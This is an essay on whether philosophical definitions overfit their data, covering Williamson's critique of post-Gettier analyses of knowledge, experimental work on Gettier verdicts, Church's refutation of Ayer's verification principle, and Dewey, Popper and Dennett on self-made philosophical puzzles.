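In philosophy the data are verdicts on imagined cases, such as the verdict that Smith does not know who will get the job. A philosopher can add a clause with "and" when a case shows that a definition lets in too much, or one with "or" when it leaves out too much. Someone might exclude Smith by adding "and the believer relied on no falsehood", and then readmit Bill, who was wrong about the exact colour of the dress, by adding "or the falsehood made no difference". In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), a draft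 of the book's second chapter, Williamson describes how definitions and counterexamples grew more complex together, much as Ptolemaic astronomers added another small circle to a planet's orbit whenever observation disagreed with theory.

Williamson concedes that we can't count the degrees of freedom in a definition of knowledge the way we count the coefficients of a polynomial, and he points out that counting is imperfect even in science. A wave has only three adjustable numbers, but with its peaks close enough together, it can fit all sorts of data that have nothing to do with waves. Argumenta devoted a special issue, *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, to Williamson's book, and its guest editors invited papers on how to make sense of the statistical notion of overfitting in philosophy.

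The comparison also fits some repairs better than others. Philosophers who amended the defeater condition added clauses. Those who proposed safety replaced justification with one condition, so their definition has as many conditions as JTB. But it still leaves a good deal of freedom, because a defender of safety can decide separately for each case what counts as "easily".

### One bad verdict

Suppose biologists permanently abandoned a theory as soon as anyone reported an observation against it. Sooner or later, a faulty observation would lead them to throw out a true theory. Williamson calls such a method *error-fragile*, a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, and he thinks many philosophers work in an uncomfortably similar way.

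One safeguard is that a verdict usually becomes standard only if most of the people whose work it affects find it convincing themselves. This catches one person's mistake but not a mistake that everybody makes, just as repeating an experiment doesn't reveal a fault in its design.

Williamson thinks that shared mistakes come from *heuristics*, quick rules of thumb that people often follow without noticing. In the first chapter, *Heuristics* (2023), he gives the example of Mary, who is in London when she takes a step towards a man and slaps him. Asked where she slapped him, people answer "in London". They have assumed that one step makes no difference to whether someone is in London, which is nearly always true, though a step can occasionally take someone out of the city. If you repeatedly apply the same rule, that a tiny change makes no difference, to a man who loses one hair at a time, you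 will conclude that he never goes bald. Being more careful may not help, because a careful person may apply the same rule more carefully.

The risk of overfitting increases with the number of cases, and epistemologists have collected scores of them. If there were sixty, and each verdict had an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that all sixty were right would be about 16%. A definition that fit all sixty verdicts would therefore probably fit at least one that was wrong.

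Williamson's evidence that the analyses of knowledge were overfitted is that they did not converge on a common answer and kept giving the wrong results for new cases. He adds that ordinary people use the word "know" quickly and easily, but working out whether one of the later definitions applies to a case is slow, like applying a complicated statute. It is hard to see how such a definition could describe the concept people are using.

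### Why Williamson does not bring back JTB

Williamson does not conclude that JTB was right all along and that we misjudge the Gettier cases. To defend JTB this way, someone would have to identify the heuristic that misleads us, show independently that people use it, and show that it produces the usual verdict on Gettier cases. They would also have to explain why the word "know" refers to justified true belief and not to something that fits our verdicts better. Williamson is not aware of any promising attempt to do any of this.

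Williamson also thinks JTB is a bad theory for reasons that don't depend on Gettier cases. We explain what animals and small children do by what they know, such as where the food is, but it seems out of place to ask whether a dog's beliefs are justified. And in simple formal models, JTB makes knowledge an odd mixture of truths and justified beliefs that may be unrelated to them. Take any true proposition T, and any proposition B that someone justifiably believes, whether or not B is true. "T or B" is true because T is. If we assume that the person is also justified in believing "T or B", then JTB counts it as knowledge. Gettier's sentence about the Ford and Barcelona is an example. Conversely, everything that JTB counts as knowledge has this form, since any proposition p is equivalent to "p or p". Williamson grants that the assumption about "or" may be unrealistic, but he doubts that a theory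 that gives such odd results in a simple model will do better in a complicated one.

Williamson conjectures that overfitting has not made philosophers reject a correct analysis of knowledge, because no correct analysis of that kind exists. This makes the case less like the spring than it first appears. He accepts the usual verdict on Gettier's own examples, so on his view the philosophers who tried to accommodate them were working from sound data. But even when every reading is accurate, a polynomial that passes through all of them may swing wildly between them if the true relation is not a polynomial. Similarly, on Williamson's view, the main trouble with the analyses of knowledge seems to be that philosophers chose the wrong kind of formula, and bad data may have made things worse.

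### Whether JTB could survive its counterexamples

Brian Weatherson was more willing to doubt the verdicts. In *What Good are Counterexamples?* (2003), he argues that our reaction to Gettier cases may have more in common with unreliable intuitions than with reliable ones. He suggests that the mark of a faulty intuition is that respecting it would mean giving up a simple, systematic and largely successful theory for a complicated and idiosyncratic one.

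This relies on a view about meaning that Weinberg summarises in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*. On this view, a word refers to whatever property best combines fit with the way people use the word and naturalness, which is roughly how real a division in the world the property marks. Justified true belief might fit our usage of "knowledge" a little less well than its rivals and still be what the word refers to, because it is more natural. Weinberg and Stephen Crowley objected that knowledge itself, unanalysed, might be more natural still. They also thought it might be impossible to tell which properties are more natural. It is hard to see how anyone could find out, for example, whether justified true belief is more natural than true belief produced by a reliable process. Weatherson and Williamson illustrate the difficulty, since both value simplicity but disagree about whether justified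 true belief has it.

Weinberg's own argument, which does not depend on naturalness, comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who applied curve-fitting to ethics. Weinberg sums it up in the motto "more noise means simpler curves". If the student knew that her readings were often wrong by 3 cm, a single high reading would give her little reason to put a bend in the line. Similarly, the more error we expect in our verdicts about knowledge, the more evidence we should demand before adding a condition to account for some of them. Weinberg thinks the verdicts are reliable enough to work with, but that the Gettier cases may be outliers.

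He concludes only that JTB might still be true. Statisticians can use formulas such as the Akaike Information Criterion to calculate how much better a theory must fit to justify an extra parameter. Nobody can apply them here, because nobody has measured how well any definition of knowledge fits our verdicts as a whole. Weinberg also notes that "knowledge is true belief" is even simpler than JTB. If we may ignore Gettier cases for the sake of simplicity, we need a reason not to ignore lucky guesses too. The obvious reason is that people deny much more firmly that lucky guesses are knowledge, so the case for keeping JTB depends a good deal on how firm the Gettier verdicts are.

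### What experiments have found

In 2001 Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported preliminary evidence that verdicts on a Gettier case varied between cultures. Their Asian participants split almost evenly over whether the person in the story had knowledge. If the result had replicated, epistemologists might have been basing their theories on the judgments of one cultural group.

Weinberg accepts that his result failed to replicate. Later researchers who repeated the study found a fairly stable tendency to deny knowledge. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, and found that people in all four countries did not judge some cases of justified true belief to be knowledge. According to Weinberg, the study used two stories with the same structure, and the share of participants who attributed knowledge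 was well below half for both stories in every country.

But the verdict was often weaker than the one people give when a belief is false. It also changed with details that should not matter. Participants in Brazil, India and Japan were more willing to attribute knowledge in the story about a hospital patient than in the other story, while the Americans treated both alike.

Weinberg collects several similar results. Machery and colleagues also found that people were less inclined to deny knowledge in a Gettier case if they had just read about a justified false belief. John Turri and colleagues found that participants were fairly willing to say that a person whose pen had been secretly swapped for a nearly identical one still knew there was a pen there. They were much less willing when the fact that made the belief true was quite different from the one the person had in mind, as with Jones's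 Ford and Brown's trip to Barcelona. In other experiments, participants attributed more knowledge when an action had a morally bad side effect than when it had a good one.

Derek Powell and colleagues tested memory as well as explicit judgement. They had people read a story in which a detective "thought" a suspect was guilty and, after a short distraction, fill in the missing verb from memory. In one version the detective's belief was justified but true only by luck, and nearly half of the readers misremembered the verb as "knew". These readers seem to have classed the case as knowledge without thinking about it. Powell and colleagues did not get this result with all their stories.

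In 2012, Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman drew a more systematic distinction between Gettier cases. In some, the person has only apparent evidence, which was never any good, for example because it came from an unreliable source. In others, the person starts with authentic evidence, and then the situation changes unnoticed. They found that people denied knowledge in the first kind of case but not in the second. Other researchers have replicated the finding several times, although they dispute how to explain it. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey ran three more experiments in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, and not all the results fit an effect that is the same in the United States and India.

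Goldman's fake barn case is perhaps the best candidate for a misread data point. Safety, a well-known repair, gained support partly because it agrees with epistemologists' usual verdict that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn. Weinberg, citing experiments from 2014 and 2015, finds very little evidence that people in general deny knowledge in such cases. If they don't, the repair was built partly around a verdict peculiar to philosophers. The question is still open, because a later replication with 4,724 participants in 19 regions found that, when the story involved counterfeit objects, people were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in an ordinary case of justified true belief than in the Gettier version.

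### What agreement among lay people shows

Philosophy students learn the Gettier cases early, and those who don't share the expected verdict may decide not to pursue epistemology. This selection could have produced the profession's agreement about the cases. The cross-cultural results count strongly against this explanation for the simple cases, since people who have never studied philosophy mostly give the same verdict, though less firmly.

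Lay agreement about Gettier's examples does not show that the verdict is true. Nearly everyone sees the same visual illusions, and Williamson expects some natural human verdicts about cases to be wrong in the same way. Agreement about a case also does not show that knowledge has a definition, since people can agree about which things are games without agreeing on a definition of "game". Weinberg's survey covers no case as contrived as the scheming farmer and his costumed dog. Philosophers used cases like that to reject the later definitions, so lay agreement about Gettier's own examples supports the first step of the debate better than the later ones.

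Jennifer Nagel has suggested to Weinberg that the agreement is more impressive than it looks. Hardly anyone meets Gettier cases in daily life, so if people react to them at all, they must have some inborn sensitivity to what is wrong in such cases. Weinberg replies that the sensitivity might not be specific to knowledge. People may notice that something has gone wrong, and their unease may then affect what they say about knowing.

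This suggests the verdicts could be useful even if JTB is true. A belief that is right by luck could be defective and still count as knowledge. Weinberg thinks safety, sensitivity and reasoning without false steps are all worth having for their own sake, whether or not any of them belongs in a definition of knowledge.

### What the failed definitions produced

Becker (2019) defends the whole tradition along similar lines in *Post-Gettier Epistemology*. He thinks each failed analysis forced people to think about knowledge in original ways, and that philosophers who despair of analysis miss this. He admits that producing ever cleverer counterexamples can look like a contest to defeat rivals, which is why these philosophers despair.

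The theory of legal evidence is a good test of this claim, because lawyers have no stake in the definition of knowledge. Suppose a hundred prisoners are in a yard and ninety-nine of them attack a guard. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty. Most people think a court should not convict him on that figure alone, although it may convict on the word of an eyewitness who is right less than 99% of the time. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that sensitivity explains the difference. If this prisoner had been the innocent one, the figure would still have been 99%, but the witness would probably not have accused him. The three don't think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake, so their proposal does not depend on whether knowledge requires sensitivity.

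This shows that something from the debate did find a use elsewhere, but it came from one of the shorter and bolder theories. It would be harder to find an outside use for the clauses that distinguish misleading defeaters from genuine ones.

### Whether stable verdicts can be noise

In October 2025, a commenter on Leiter Reports' *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* objected to Williamson's book. Ordinary mistakes in speech, the commenter argued, show up as departures from how competent speakers talk, whereas Williamson labels a robust pattern of competent use a mistake and blames a heuristic for it. The commenter thinks a theory of meaning should explain such patterns, and doubts that overfitting is more than a rough description of what happens in the study of language. The objection is strongest when the theory is about language, because how competent speakers use a word is at least part of what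 gives it its meaning. It also applies to some extent to the Gettier verdicts, since "know" is a word too, but Williamson accepts those verdicts anyway.

Another commenter saw a tension with Williamson's earlier work. Williamson had long argued that a person's evidence is what they know, so evidence is never false. Now he speaks of "data", which can be false. If philosophers must start from such data, the sceptical worry that our starting points are unreliable can return, though his earlier view was supposed to block it.

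A philosopher who likes a simple theory could also overfit by inventing a new heuristic for each awkward verdict, which would give as much freedom as adding another clause to the theory. To guard against this, Williamson says that a proposed heuristic should be simple, quick and useful enough for people to have a reason to use it, that philosophers should resist adding exceptions to it, and that experiments must eventually test whether people do use it. Nobody has yet identified a heuristic that produces the Gettier verdicts.

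Daniel Greco, who reviewed the book, gives a good example of how making a model more flexible can make it predict less. In Greco's *Biting Bullets*, a person hears that a die has landed on a prime number. The standard model of belief represents her as ruling out 1, 4 and 6, and it implies which bets she should now accept. But she may not know which numbers are prime. To allow for this, one can add imaginary possibilities in which 4 is prime. The model can then represent her confusion, but it no longer implies anything about how she will bet unless someone adds that separately. Greco prefers a theory that explains some cases and gets others wrong.

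Williamson argues that modern AI doesn't refute this way of thinking, even though AI systems have enormous numbers of parameters and still predict new data well. They usually learn from vast and mostly accurate data sets, he says, and people judge them by their predictions rather than by how much they explain. A system trained on human verdicts about thousands of imagined cases might well learn to answer new ones as people do. But it would also copy the errors that come from our heuristics, and we couldn't learn from it which verdicts were errors.

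### Fitting the known cases and fitting all of them

Someone who wants to define knowledge needs a definition that is right about every case, including those nobody has thought of. Success with the published examples is a proxy for that, and pursuing the proxy can make the definition worse on new cases. This happened to the student with the ruler. When she chose the curve over the line, her error on the old readings fell to zero, but her error on the next one rose from 0.6 cm to 30 cm. This is a Goodhart effect, and it can also occur when developers train an AI system too hard against an imperfect judge. Extra degrees of freedom make the effect worse because they offer more ways to match the known cases by accident.

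Later definitions of knowledge clearly did better on the proxy, since they give the usual verdict on many more of the published examples than JTB does. It is much less clear that they did worse on the target. In the spring example, the sixth reading was simply the next weight, whereas a critic designs a counterexample to defeat one particular definition. A definition could therefore be right about more cases than JTB and still meet a counterexample within a year. The long series of refutations shows that the definitions were false, but not that they were worse than the ones they replaced.

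Statisticians check for overfitting by holding back some of their data. Philosophers could do something similar by asking people who have never seen the definitions to write new cases, collecting verdicts on them, and comparing how well JTB and its successors match those verdicts. It would be strong evidence of overfitting if the successors did worse than JTB, and Becker's defence would look much stronger if they did better.

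A Goodhart effect also requires that people optimise for the proxy, and the evidence for that here is mostly testimony. Williamson (2026), in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, writes that "the de facto professional incentives have rewarded overfitting" and that philosophers treat complicating a theory as if it had no drawbacks. He knows the profession well, but he gives no figures on what journals accepted or whom departments hired. He describes drift rather than gaming, since he thinks few philosophers were ever taught that a close fit could be a fault. It would help to know whether philosophers keep patching a definition for just as long when critics can refute it by proof rather than by a verdict about an imagined case.

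## Repairing the verification principle: a loop with a strict check

Philosophers also spent decades repairing a definition that critics could refute by proof. According to the *verification principle*, the central doctrine of logical positivism, a factual statement is meaningful only if observation could bear on its truth. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who began meeting in the early 1920s, developed the idea. A. J. Ayer, who attended their meetings in 1933, popularised it in English with his 1936 book *Language, Truth and Logic*.

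### Separating sense from nonsense

The positivists wanted to end disputes that no observation could settle, such as whether reality is ultimately one thing or many. In the introduction to his anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959), Ayer contrasts them with earlier critics of metaphysics such as Kant, who argued that human understanding falls into contradictions when it goes beyond possible experience. The positivists argued instead that metaphysical sentences do not state anything, true or false.

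Ayer divided meaningful statements into two kinds. *Analytic* statements, such as those of logic and mathematics, are true whatever the world is like. A statement is factual if some possible observation would help to confirm or refute it. Ayer counted everything else as nonsense, although it may express a feeling. The observation need not be possible in practice. No rocket in 1936 could reach the far side of the moon, but Ayer knew what he would have to see there to decide whether it had mountains. He could think of no observation that would help to decide whether "the Absolute", some metaphysicians' name for ultimate reality, evolves. Blumson (2020), in *Relevance and Verification*, points out that Ayer also relied on the principle in his arguments about God, ethics, the self and other minds.

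The difficulty was to say exactly when observation bears on a statement. If a factual statement has to follow from a finite set of observations, then "all men are mortal" counts as nonsense, because no finite number of deaths guarantees it. Karl Popper suggested requiring instead that observation could refute the statement. But Ayer notes that this would allow us to say that there are no abominable snowmen but not that there are some, since failing to find any would never prove that none existed.

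Allowing statements that meet either requirement still excludes too much. *Verificationism* (2011), a set of University of Notre Dame course notes, gives the example "for every question, there is an answer". Nobody could verify this without checking every question, or refute it without showing that some question has no answer anywhere. Claims about electrons are also a problem, because physicists use them to explain observations but cannot deduce them from observations. The positivists admired science and were unwilling to call any of this nonsense.

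### Ayer's two criteria

Ayer's 1936 criterion admitted more statements. A statement S is factual if S and some other premises together imply an observation statement that those premises alone do not. So S has to make a difference to what one can expect to observe. "Every liquid has a boiling point" passes, because together with "this is a liquid" it implies "this has a boiling point".

But Ayer had put no restriction on the other premises. Isaiah Berlin objected in the late 1930s that the criterion let in nonsense such as "this logical problem is green". Together with the premise "I dislike whatever is green", it implies that I dislike this logical problem, which I can observe. Ayer accepted the objection in his second edition, in 1946, and generalised it. For any statement S and any observation statement O, S and the premise "if S then O" together imply O, and the premise alone does not.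 "The absolute is lazy" therefore counts as factual, because it implies "this is red" when combined with "if the absolute is lazy, then this is red".

David Lewis (1988), in *Ayer's First Empiricist Criterion of Meaning*, pointed out a gap in this proof 42 years later, but showed that the gap does not save the criterion. Sometimes "if S then O" implies O by itself, so S adds nothing. For example, "if this is not red, then this is red" implies that this is red. This happens only when "S or O" is analytic. Suppose "S or O" were analytic for every observation statement O, including two that conflict, such as "it's light" and "it's dark". If S were false, both would have to be true, which is impossible. So S cannot be false, which makes it analytic. Every statement is therefore either factual or analytic, and the criterion rules out nothing as nonsense.

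Ayer's revision of 1946 restricted the extra premises. *What Hempel didnt say about Ayer* (2009), a blog post, reproduces his wording, which comes to this:

- A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if together with one or more observation statements it implies a further observation statement that they do not imply alone.
- A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if together with other premises it implies a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not imply alone, and each of those premises is analytic, directly verifiable, or already shown to be indirectly verifiable.

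A factual statement must be verifiable in one of these ways. The definition of indirect verifiability uses the term it defines, but it is not circular, because we start from directly verifiable statements and build on them. The definition also seems to block the earlier trick. Before using "if the absolute is lazy, then this is red" as a premise, we would have to show that this sentence is itself verifiable, and it appears to have no connection with observation unless the absolute's laziness already has one.

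### Church's proof

Three years later, the logician Alonzo Church refuted the revised criterion in a two-page review, *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (1949). He needed only three observation statements, O1, O2 and O3, none of which implies either of the others. For example, let O1 be "the kettle is hot", O2 "the cup is red" and O3 "the lamp is on". Let S be any sentence whatever, such as "the absolute is lazy". Now combine them into a formula F:

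(not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S)

In words, either the kettle is not hot and the cup is red, or the lamp is on and the absolute is not lazy.

1. Add O1 to F. Since the kettle is hot, the first half of F is false, so the second half must be true and the lamp is on. The hot kettle alone does not imply this, so F is directly verifiable, and Ayer's rules allow it as a premise.
2. Add S to F. If the absolute is lazy, the second half of F is false, so the first half must be true and the cup is red. Unless F already implies this by itself, S has made a difference, and S is indirectly verifiable.
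3. Suppose that F does imply O2 by itself. Then each half of F implies it, so "O3 and not-S" implies O2. O3 alone does not imply O2, so not-S has made a difference, and not-S is directly verifiable.

For any sentence S, then, either S or its denial meets the criterion. It would be very odd to call a sentence nonsense but its denial meaningful, so in effect the criterion counts every sentence as meaningful.

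The exception in step 3 can occur. If S is "the lamp is on and the cup is not red", both halves of F imply that the cup is red. But the denial of this S has an observable consequence, that if the lamp is on, the cup is red. The exception arises only in cases like this, where observation already bears on S, so Ayer cannot use it to exclude the lazy absolute.

Four sentences can be true or false in only sixteen combinations, so a reader or a computer can confirm the deductions in steps 1 and 2 by checking every combination. This doesn't require any judgment about cases, such as whether a man who counted ten coins has knowledge.

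### Patches after the proof

Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science close to the Vienna Circle, surveyed the attempts in a 1950 paper reprinted in *Logical Positivism*. He reported Church's result and added his own objection. If a statement passes Ayer's revised criterion, it still passes after adding "and the absolute is perfect", because everything that follows from the original also follows from the longer version. Hempel concluded that it was "useless to continue the search" for a criterion based on what individual sentences imply about observations.

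He proposed instead that a sentence is meaningful if one can translate it into a language built from logic and words for observable properties. This soon ran into trouble with words like "temperature". Suppose we define "x has a temperature of c degrees" as "if a thermometer is touching x, it reads c degrees". In the logic Hempel was using, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so an object with no thermometer touching it would have every temperature at once. The definition is meant to cover what a thermometer *would* read, but Hempel thought nobody had a satisfactory theory of statements about what would happen. He tried weaker links between theory and observation, and in remarks for the 1959 anthology he gave up the translation idea too. He now thought the sharp division between meaningful and meaningless sentences had "lost its promise". He recommended studying things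 that come in degrees, such as how simple a theory is, how much it explains and predicts, and how well the evidence supports it.

Other philosophers kept trying to repair the principle. In his study of twelve journals, Weatherson places 403 articles under *Verification*, slightly more than the average of about 360 for his ninety topics. It is the twelfth largest topic by his weighted count. The discussion lasts from about 1936 to 1980, and the most common year of publication is 1950. Robert Brown and John Watling's "Amending the Verification Principle" (1951), one of the articles that fit the topic best, already takes what Weatherson calls the "one patch per puncture" approach. He remarks in his *Introduction* that there are so many attempts to save the principle that they are basically one of the ninety topics.

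The 403 articles include a number of early papers on "if … would" statements that aren't repairs. The model may have put them here because verificationists found such statements so hard to deal with. Still, the topic is about four times the size of Weatherson's *Gettier* subtopic. He did not find a comparable body of work defending positivism, or any notable decline in metaphysics and the philosophy of mind, which the positivists had attacked. Most of the Vienna Circle's early work was in German, and Weatherson acknowledges that he may have missed the movement's rise because he chose English-language journals, but that choice doesn't so easily explain why metaphysics in those journals carried on as before.

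Blumson lists 26 publications that revise Ayer's criterion or criticise the revisions, though the list is not meant to be complete. Four date from the 1950s, nine from the 1980s, and the latest from 2003. He finds no consensus that any revision succeeds. In 1988 Lewis complained of a "puncture-and-patch industry", with "ever-increasing complexity and ever-diminishing contact with any intuitive idea" of what makes a statement empirical (the second phrase is quoted in the slides *The return of a demarcation problem*). His complaint closely resembles Williamson's about definitions of knowledge, although the data here were not verdicts on strange cases.

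In *Statements partly about observation*, also from 1988, Lewis himself went back to what an empiricist should want. Someone who accepts only statements entirely about observation has to reject theoretical science along with metaphysics. Science is partly about what we observe and partly about its hidden causes, and Lewis doubted that anyone could credibly separate a meaningful part from a meaningless one. A sensible empiricist will therefore also accept statements that are only partly about observation. This argument at least gives a reason for the form of the criterion, while adding another clause to block Church's formula would not.

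### What proof could and could not settle

Church's proof made the 1946 criterion very hard to defend. An epistemologist who dislikes the usual verdict on the fake barns can say that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, and some people will agree, but anyone who wants to resist Church's proof has to reject a step of ordinary logic. Blumson does something like this for the 1936 criterion. He adopts *relevant logic*, on which a conditional is true only if its first part is relevant to its second. This logic also gives up the rule that "A or B" and "not A" together imply B, which Church's proof uses twice. But Blumson concedes that in many relevant logics, S still passes whenever "if S then O" does not imply O by itself. In those logics, his version can exclude nonsense only in the case that Ayer overlooked, where "if S then O" does imply O by itself.

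Another reply is that logic does not apply to nonsense. Students in Hempel's seminar pointed out that "S or N" follows from S only if N is a statement, meaning something true or false, so he qualified two of his objections to the strictest versions of the principle. A defender of Ayer could say the same about Church's formula, since it contains the sentence being tested, but would then have to know whether that sentence was meaningful before using the criterion to find out.

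Even with proofs, the debate still depended partly on judgement. Philosophers rejected the strictest versions of the principle because they were sure that laws of nature are meaningful, and Lewis observes that Berlin's example works only if "this logical problem is green" is nonsense. But these judgements are less contentious than most verdicts about knowledge. Church did not rely on any of them, because a criterion meant to exclude nonsense fails if it excludes nothing, whichever sentences one thinks are nonsense.

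Even with a strict check available, not everybody checked carefully. Lewis found that Church, Hempel, Israel Scheffler and, as late as 1985, John Foster had all repeated or endorsed Ayer's faulty argument. But Lewis identified the missing case exactly and supplied it within two pages, and any reader can confirm that he was right. Nobody has been able to do this for the fake barn verdict, despite experiments with thousands of participants.

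The check therefore stopped philosophers from settling on a broken definition. It did not stop the repairs, partly because Church had refuted only one definition, so after 1949 a philosopher could still sensibly hope that a better criterion would work. Hempel expected the next ones to fail because the earlier ones had, which is a reasonable inference but not a proof. Zagzebski's recipe, by contrast, covers every definition of knowledge on which the added condition leaves room for error, although it depends on an intuitive verdict. Philosophers mostly lost interest in the end, but it is hard to say how much the proofs contributed. War and exile had broken up the Vienna Circle, and by the 1950s many British philosophers preferred to study how people ordinarily use words.

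Proof also could not show whether a successful criterion would be worth having. In 1959 Ayer conceded that the most the positivists had proved was that metaphysical statements belong to a different category from those of logic, science and common sense. He wrote that it does not follow that they are meaningless "unless one makes it follow", and he now defended the principle as a convention. Even a perfect criterion would therefore have left the main dispute open. Ayer also reported that the positivists had used the principle without waiting for a precise version, because they thought its general meaning was clear enough. This makes it harder to see what the later patches were for, unless people found the logical problem interesting in itself. Blumson, whose patch came 84 years after Ayer's book, says he wants only to defend Ayer's criterion against the charge that it excludes nothing, not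 to defend logical positivism.

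## The charge that philosophers study puzzles of their own making

Work like Blumson's invites a complaint that philosophers have made for more than a century, that many of their colleagues' problems come from other philosophers and matter to nobody else. These are two separate objections, because a problem that comes from a philosophy book may still concern something everyone deals with. Problems that began in ordinary life may also narrow until only specialists care about them.

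### Dewey, Moore and Popper

In *The Need for a Recovery of Philosophy*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1917) asked whether his colleagues' problems were still genuine, or whether philosophers went on discussing them mainly because earlier philosophers had. He was more interested in this than in whether his colleagues had the right answers.

Dewey's main example was the idea of experience. He thought most philosophers took experience to be private to a mind that views the world from outside. They then had to explain how such a mind could know anything beyond its own contents, and rival schools formed around different answers. Dewey thought their dispute mattered much less than the assumption they shared. If experience is what goes on between a living creature and its surroundings, as biology suggests, the creature was never cut off from the world, and the problem the schools were trying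 to solve does not arise.

Dewey partly blamed universities. He argued that when philosophy exists largely as something to teach, philosophers discuss other people's views instead of responding to current difficulties. They also concentrate on points that divide people into schools, and treat a criticism of one school as proof of its opposite. He wanted them to turn from "the problems of philosophers" to "the problems of men". Yet he conceded that artificial problems had produced ideas that culture could not do without, including some of Spinoza's, Kant's and Hegel's. He warned only against treating the value of these ideas as evidence for the systems they came from.

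The English philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that neither the world nor the sciences would ever have suggested a philosophical problem to him, and that he got his problems from what other philosophers had said about them. Whitehead Encyclopedia's *George Edward Moore (1873–1958)* quotes a story from his autobiography. When Moore was an undergraduate, Bertrand Russell invited him to tea to meet J. M. E. McTaggart, who remarked that time is unreal. Moore thought this "perfectly monstrous". Prospect contrasts Moore with Russell, who wanted a firm foundation for his beliefs, and with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who was tormented by logical contradictions.

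Moore's admission is only about where his problems came from, so it is less damaging than it sounds. Someone who has never heard of McTaggart can still see that if time is unreal, nobody has ever eaten breakfast before lunch.

Karl Popper thought origins mattered more than this. In *The Nature of Philosophical Problems and Their Roots in Science*, Popper (1952) claimed that genuine philosophical problems always grow out of urgent problems outside philosophy, for example in mathematics, politics or religion, and die if those roots decay. He gave the example of Plato's theory of Forms, on which the things we see are imperfect copies of perfect, abstract ones. Popper thought we can understand this theory only as a response to a crisis in Greek science. The Pythagoreans had held that all things are in essence numbers, and then the Greeks discovered that the square root of two is not a ratio of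 whole numbers. A student who reads Plato without knowing this finds very difficult abstractions and cannot tell what they were for. Popper feared that students taught this way would only learn to imitate the style, and that people with no pressing problem of their own would produce exercises in whatever method was fashionable.

Popper's standard is hard to apply, because a patient historian can find a root outside philosophy for almost any debate. The verification principle was rooted in the positivists' admiration for physics, but that doesn't tell us whether the patches of the 1980s were still connected to that root. Popper also warned against closing down work that looks like nonsense. The early calculus was full of paradoxes, and he thought Bishop Berkeley's criticisms of it were fundamentally right. Mathematicians needed about a hundred years to give it reasonably good foundations.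 If the critics had succeeded in getting rid of it, they would have destroyed one of the most important developments in the history of thought.

### Dennett's altered chess game

The best-known modern version of the charge is *Higher-order truths about chmess* (2006), an essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to its abstract, many projects in contemporary philosophy are "artifactual puzzles of no abiding significance", and graduate students are easily lured into devoting their careers to them.

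Dennett's *Higher Order Truths about Chmess* (2007) starts with ordinary chess. Anyone who knows the rules can work out truths about the game without watching anyone play, such as that White has exactly twenty legal opening moves, or that a king and a lone bishop cannot achieve checkmate. Other truths are much harder to find. People used a computer to find a guaranteed win that takes more than two hundred moves without a capture, which nobody had thought possible.

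Dennett then invents chmess, which is chess except that the king moves two squares instead of one. Chmess has as many truths as chess, and they are just as hard to discover. For example, if the king must move exactly two squares, we can prove that neither king can ever threaten the other, though nobody needs to know this. A king can only threaten or move to squares on its own rank or two ranks away. White's king starts on rank 1, so it always stays on odd ranks, while Black's starts on rank 8 and always stays on even ranks.

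If people studied chmess, they would make mistakes and correct one another. Dennett imagines Smith arguing in 2002 that Jones's 1989 proof is flawed, and someone else replying that Smith relies on a lemma of Brown's that Garfinkle has challenged. These are the "higher-order truths" of Dennett's title. Finding them could take brilliance, but Dennett quotes the psychologist Donald Hebb's remark that "If it isn't worth doing, it isn't worth doing well."

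The title is a little misleading, since chess has higher-order truths too, and if chess is worthwhile, so is correcting a mistaken proof about it. A long chain of replies is therefore no evidence against a literature. Its value depends on whether the original question is worth answering and whether the replies still help to answer it.

Dennett also explains how able people get drawn in. In his example, Jones is a bright student who doubts she has any talent for philosophy. Professor Brown's discussion of a hot topic intrigues her, and she writes a paper on it. Brown gives her an A and tells her she has real talent. She learns the rules of this game and plays it with other students who are good at it. They set aside doubts about its basic assumptions "for the sake of argument", and they publish. Nobody in the story is cynical, so it describes drift rather than gaming. But Jones's evidence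 that the topic is worthwhile comes from people with a vested interest in keeping the game going.

Another route begins when an eminent philosopher, whom Dennett calls Professor Goofmaker, publishes a claim that is a little too bold. A beginner can get noticed with a first paper attacking it, and so can a dozen others. Once they have all answered each other, the beginner is an expert on how to deal with responses to Goofmaker's overstatement. Goofmaker gains too, because a more careful claim would have attracted less attention.

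Dennett proposes two tests. The outsider test asks whether anyone outside academic philosophy can be made to care whether, say, Jones's counterexample works against Smith's principle. The beginner test asks whether undergraduates new to the subject "get it" when taught it. He calls both tests only warning signs, and says that some forbiddingly difficult topics are well worth pursuing even though they don't interest the uninitiated.

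Dennett's own story shows a weakness in the beginner test. Jones was a beginner when she first heard about the topic, and she saw the point of it. A good teacher can make almost any puzzle absorbing for an hour, and the students who become absorbed are the ones who stay, so asking the students who left would be a better test.

Dennett also asks whether philosophers would rather solve a major problem so conclusively that part of the field closes down and they become a footnote, or write a book so perplexing that it stays on reading lists for centuries. The question is from his 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, as described on Philosophical Disquisitions, a blog by a legal academic. Dennett reports that philosophers often admit they would choose the perplexing book. The blogger objects that anyone who really solved a major problem would probably become famous for it.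 The anecdote is not evidence that these philosophers write bad work on purpose, but it does suggest that some of them know they want something other than the truth. A charge of gaming would need much more evidence of this kind.

### How later critics differ

In *Philosophy or Auto-Anthropology?*, Dennett (2019) criticises philosophers' choice of problems, not their use of armchair methods. He mostly agrees with Timothy Williamson that armchair philosophy resembles mathematics or computer modelling. At its best, he says, it works out the assumptions and implications of serious bodies of thought and helps people to ask better questions.

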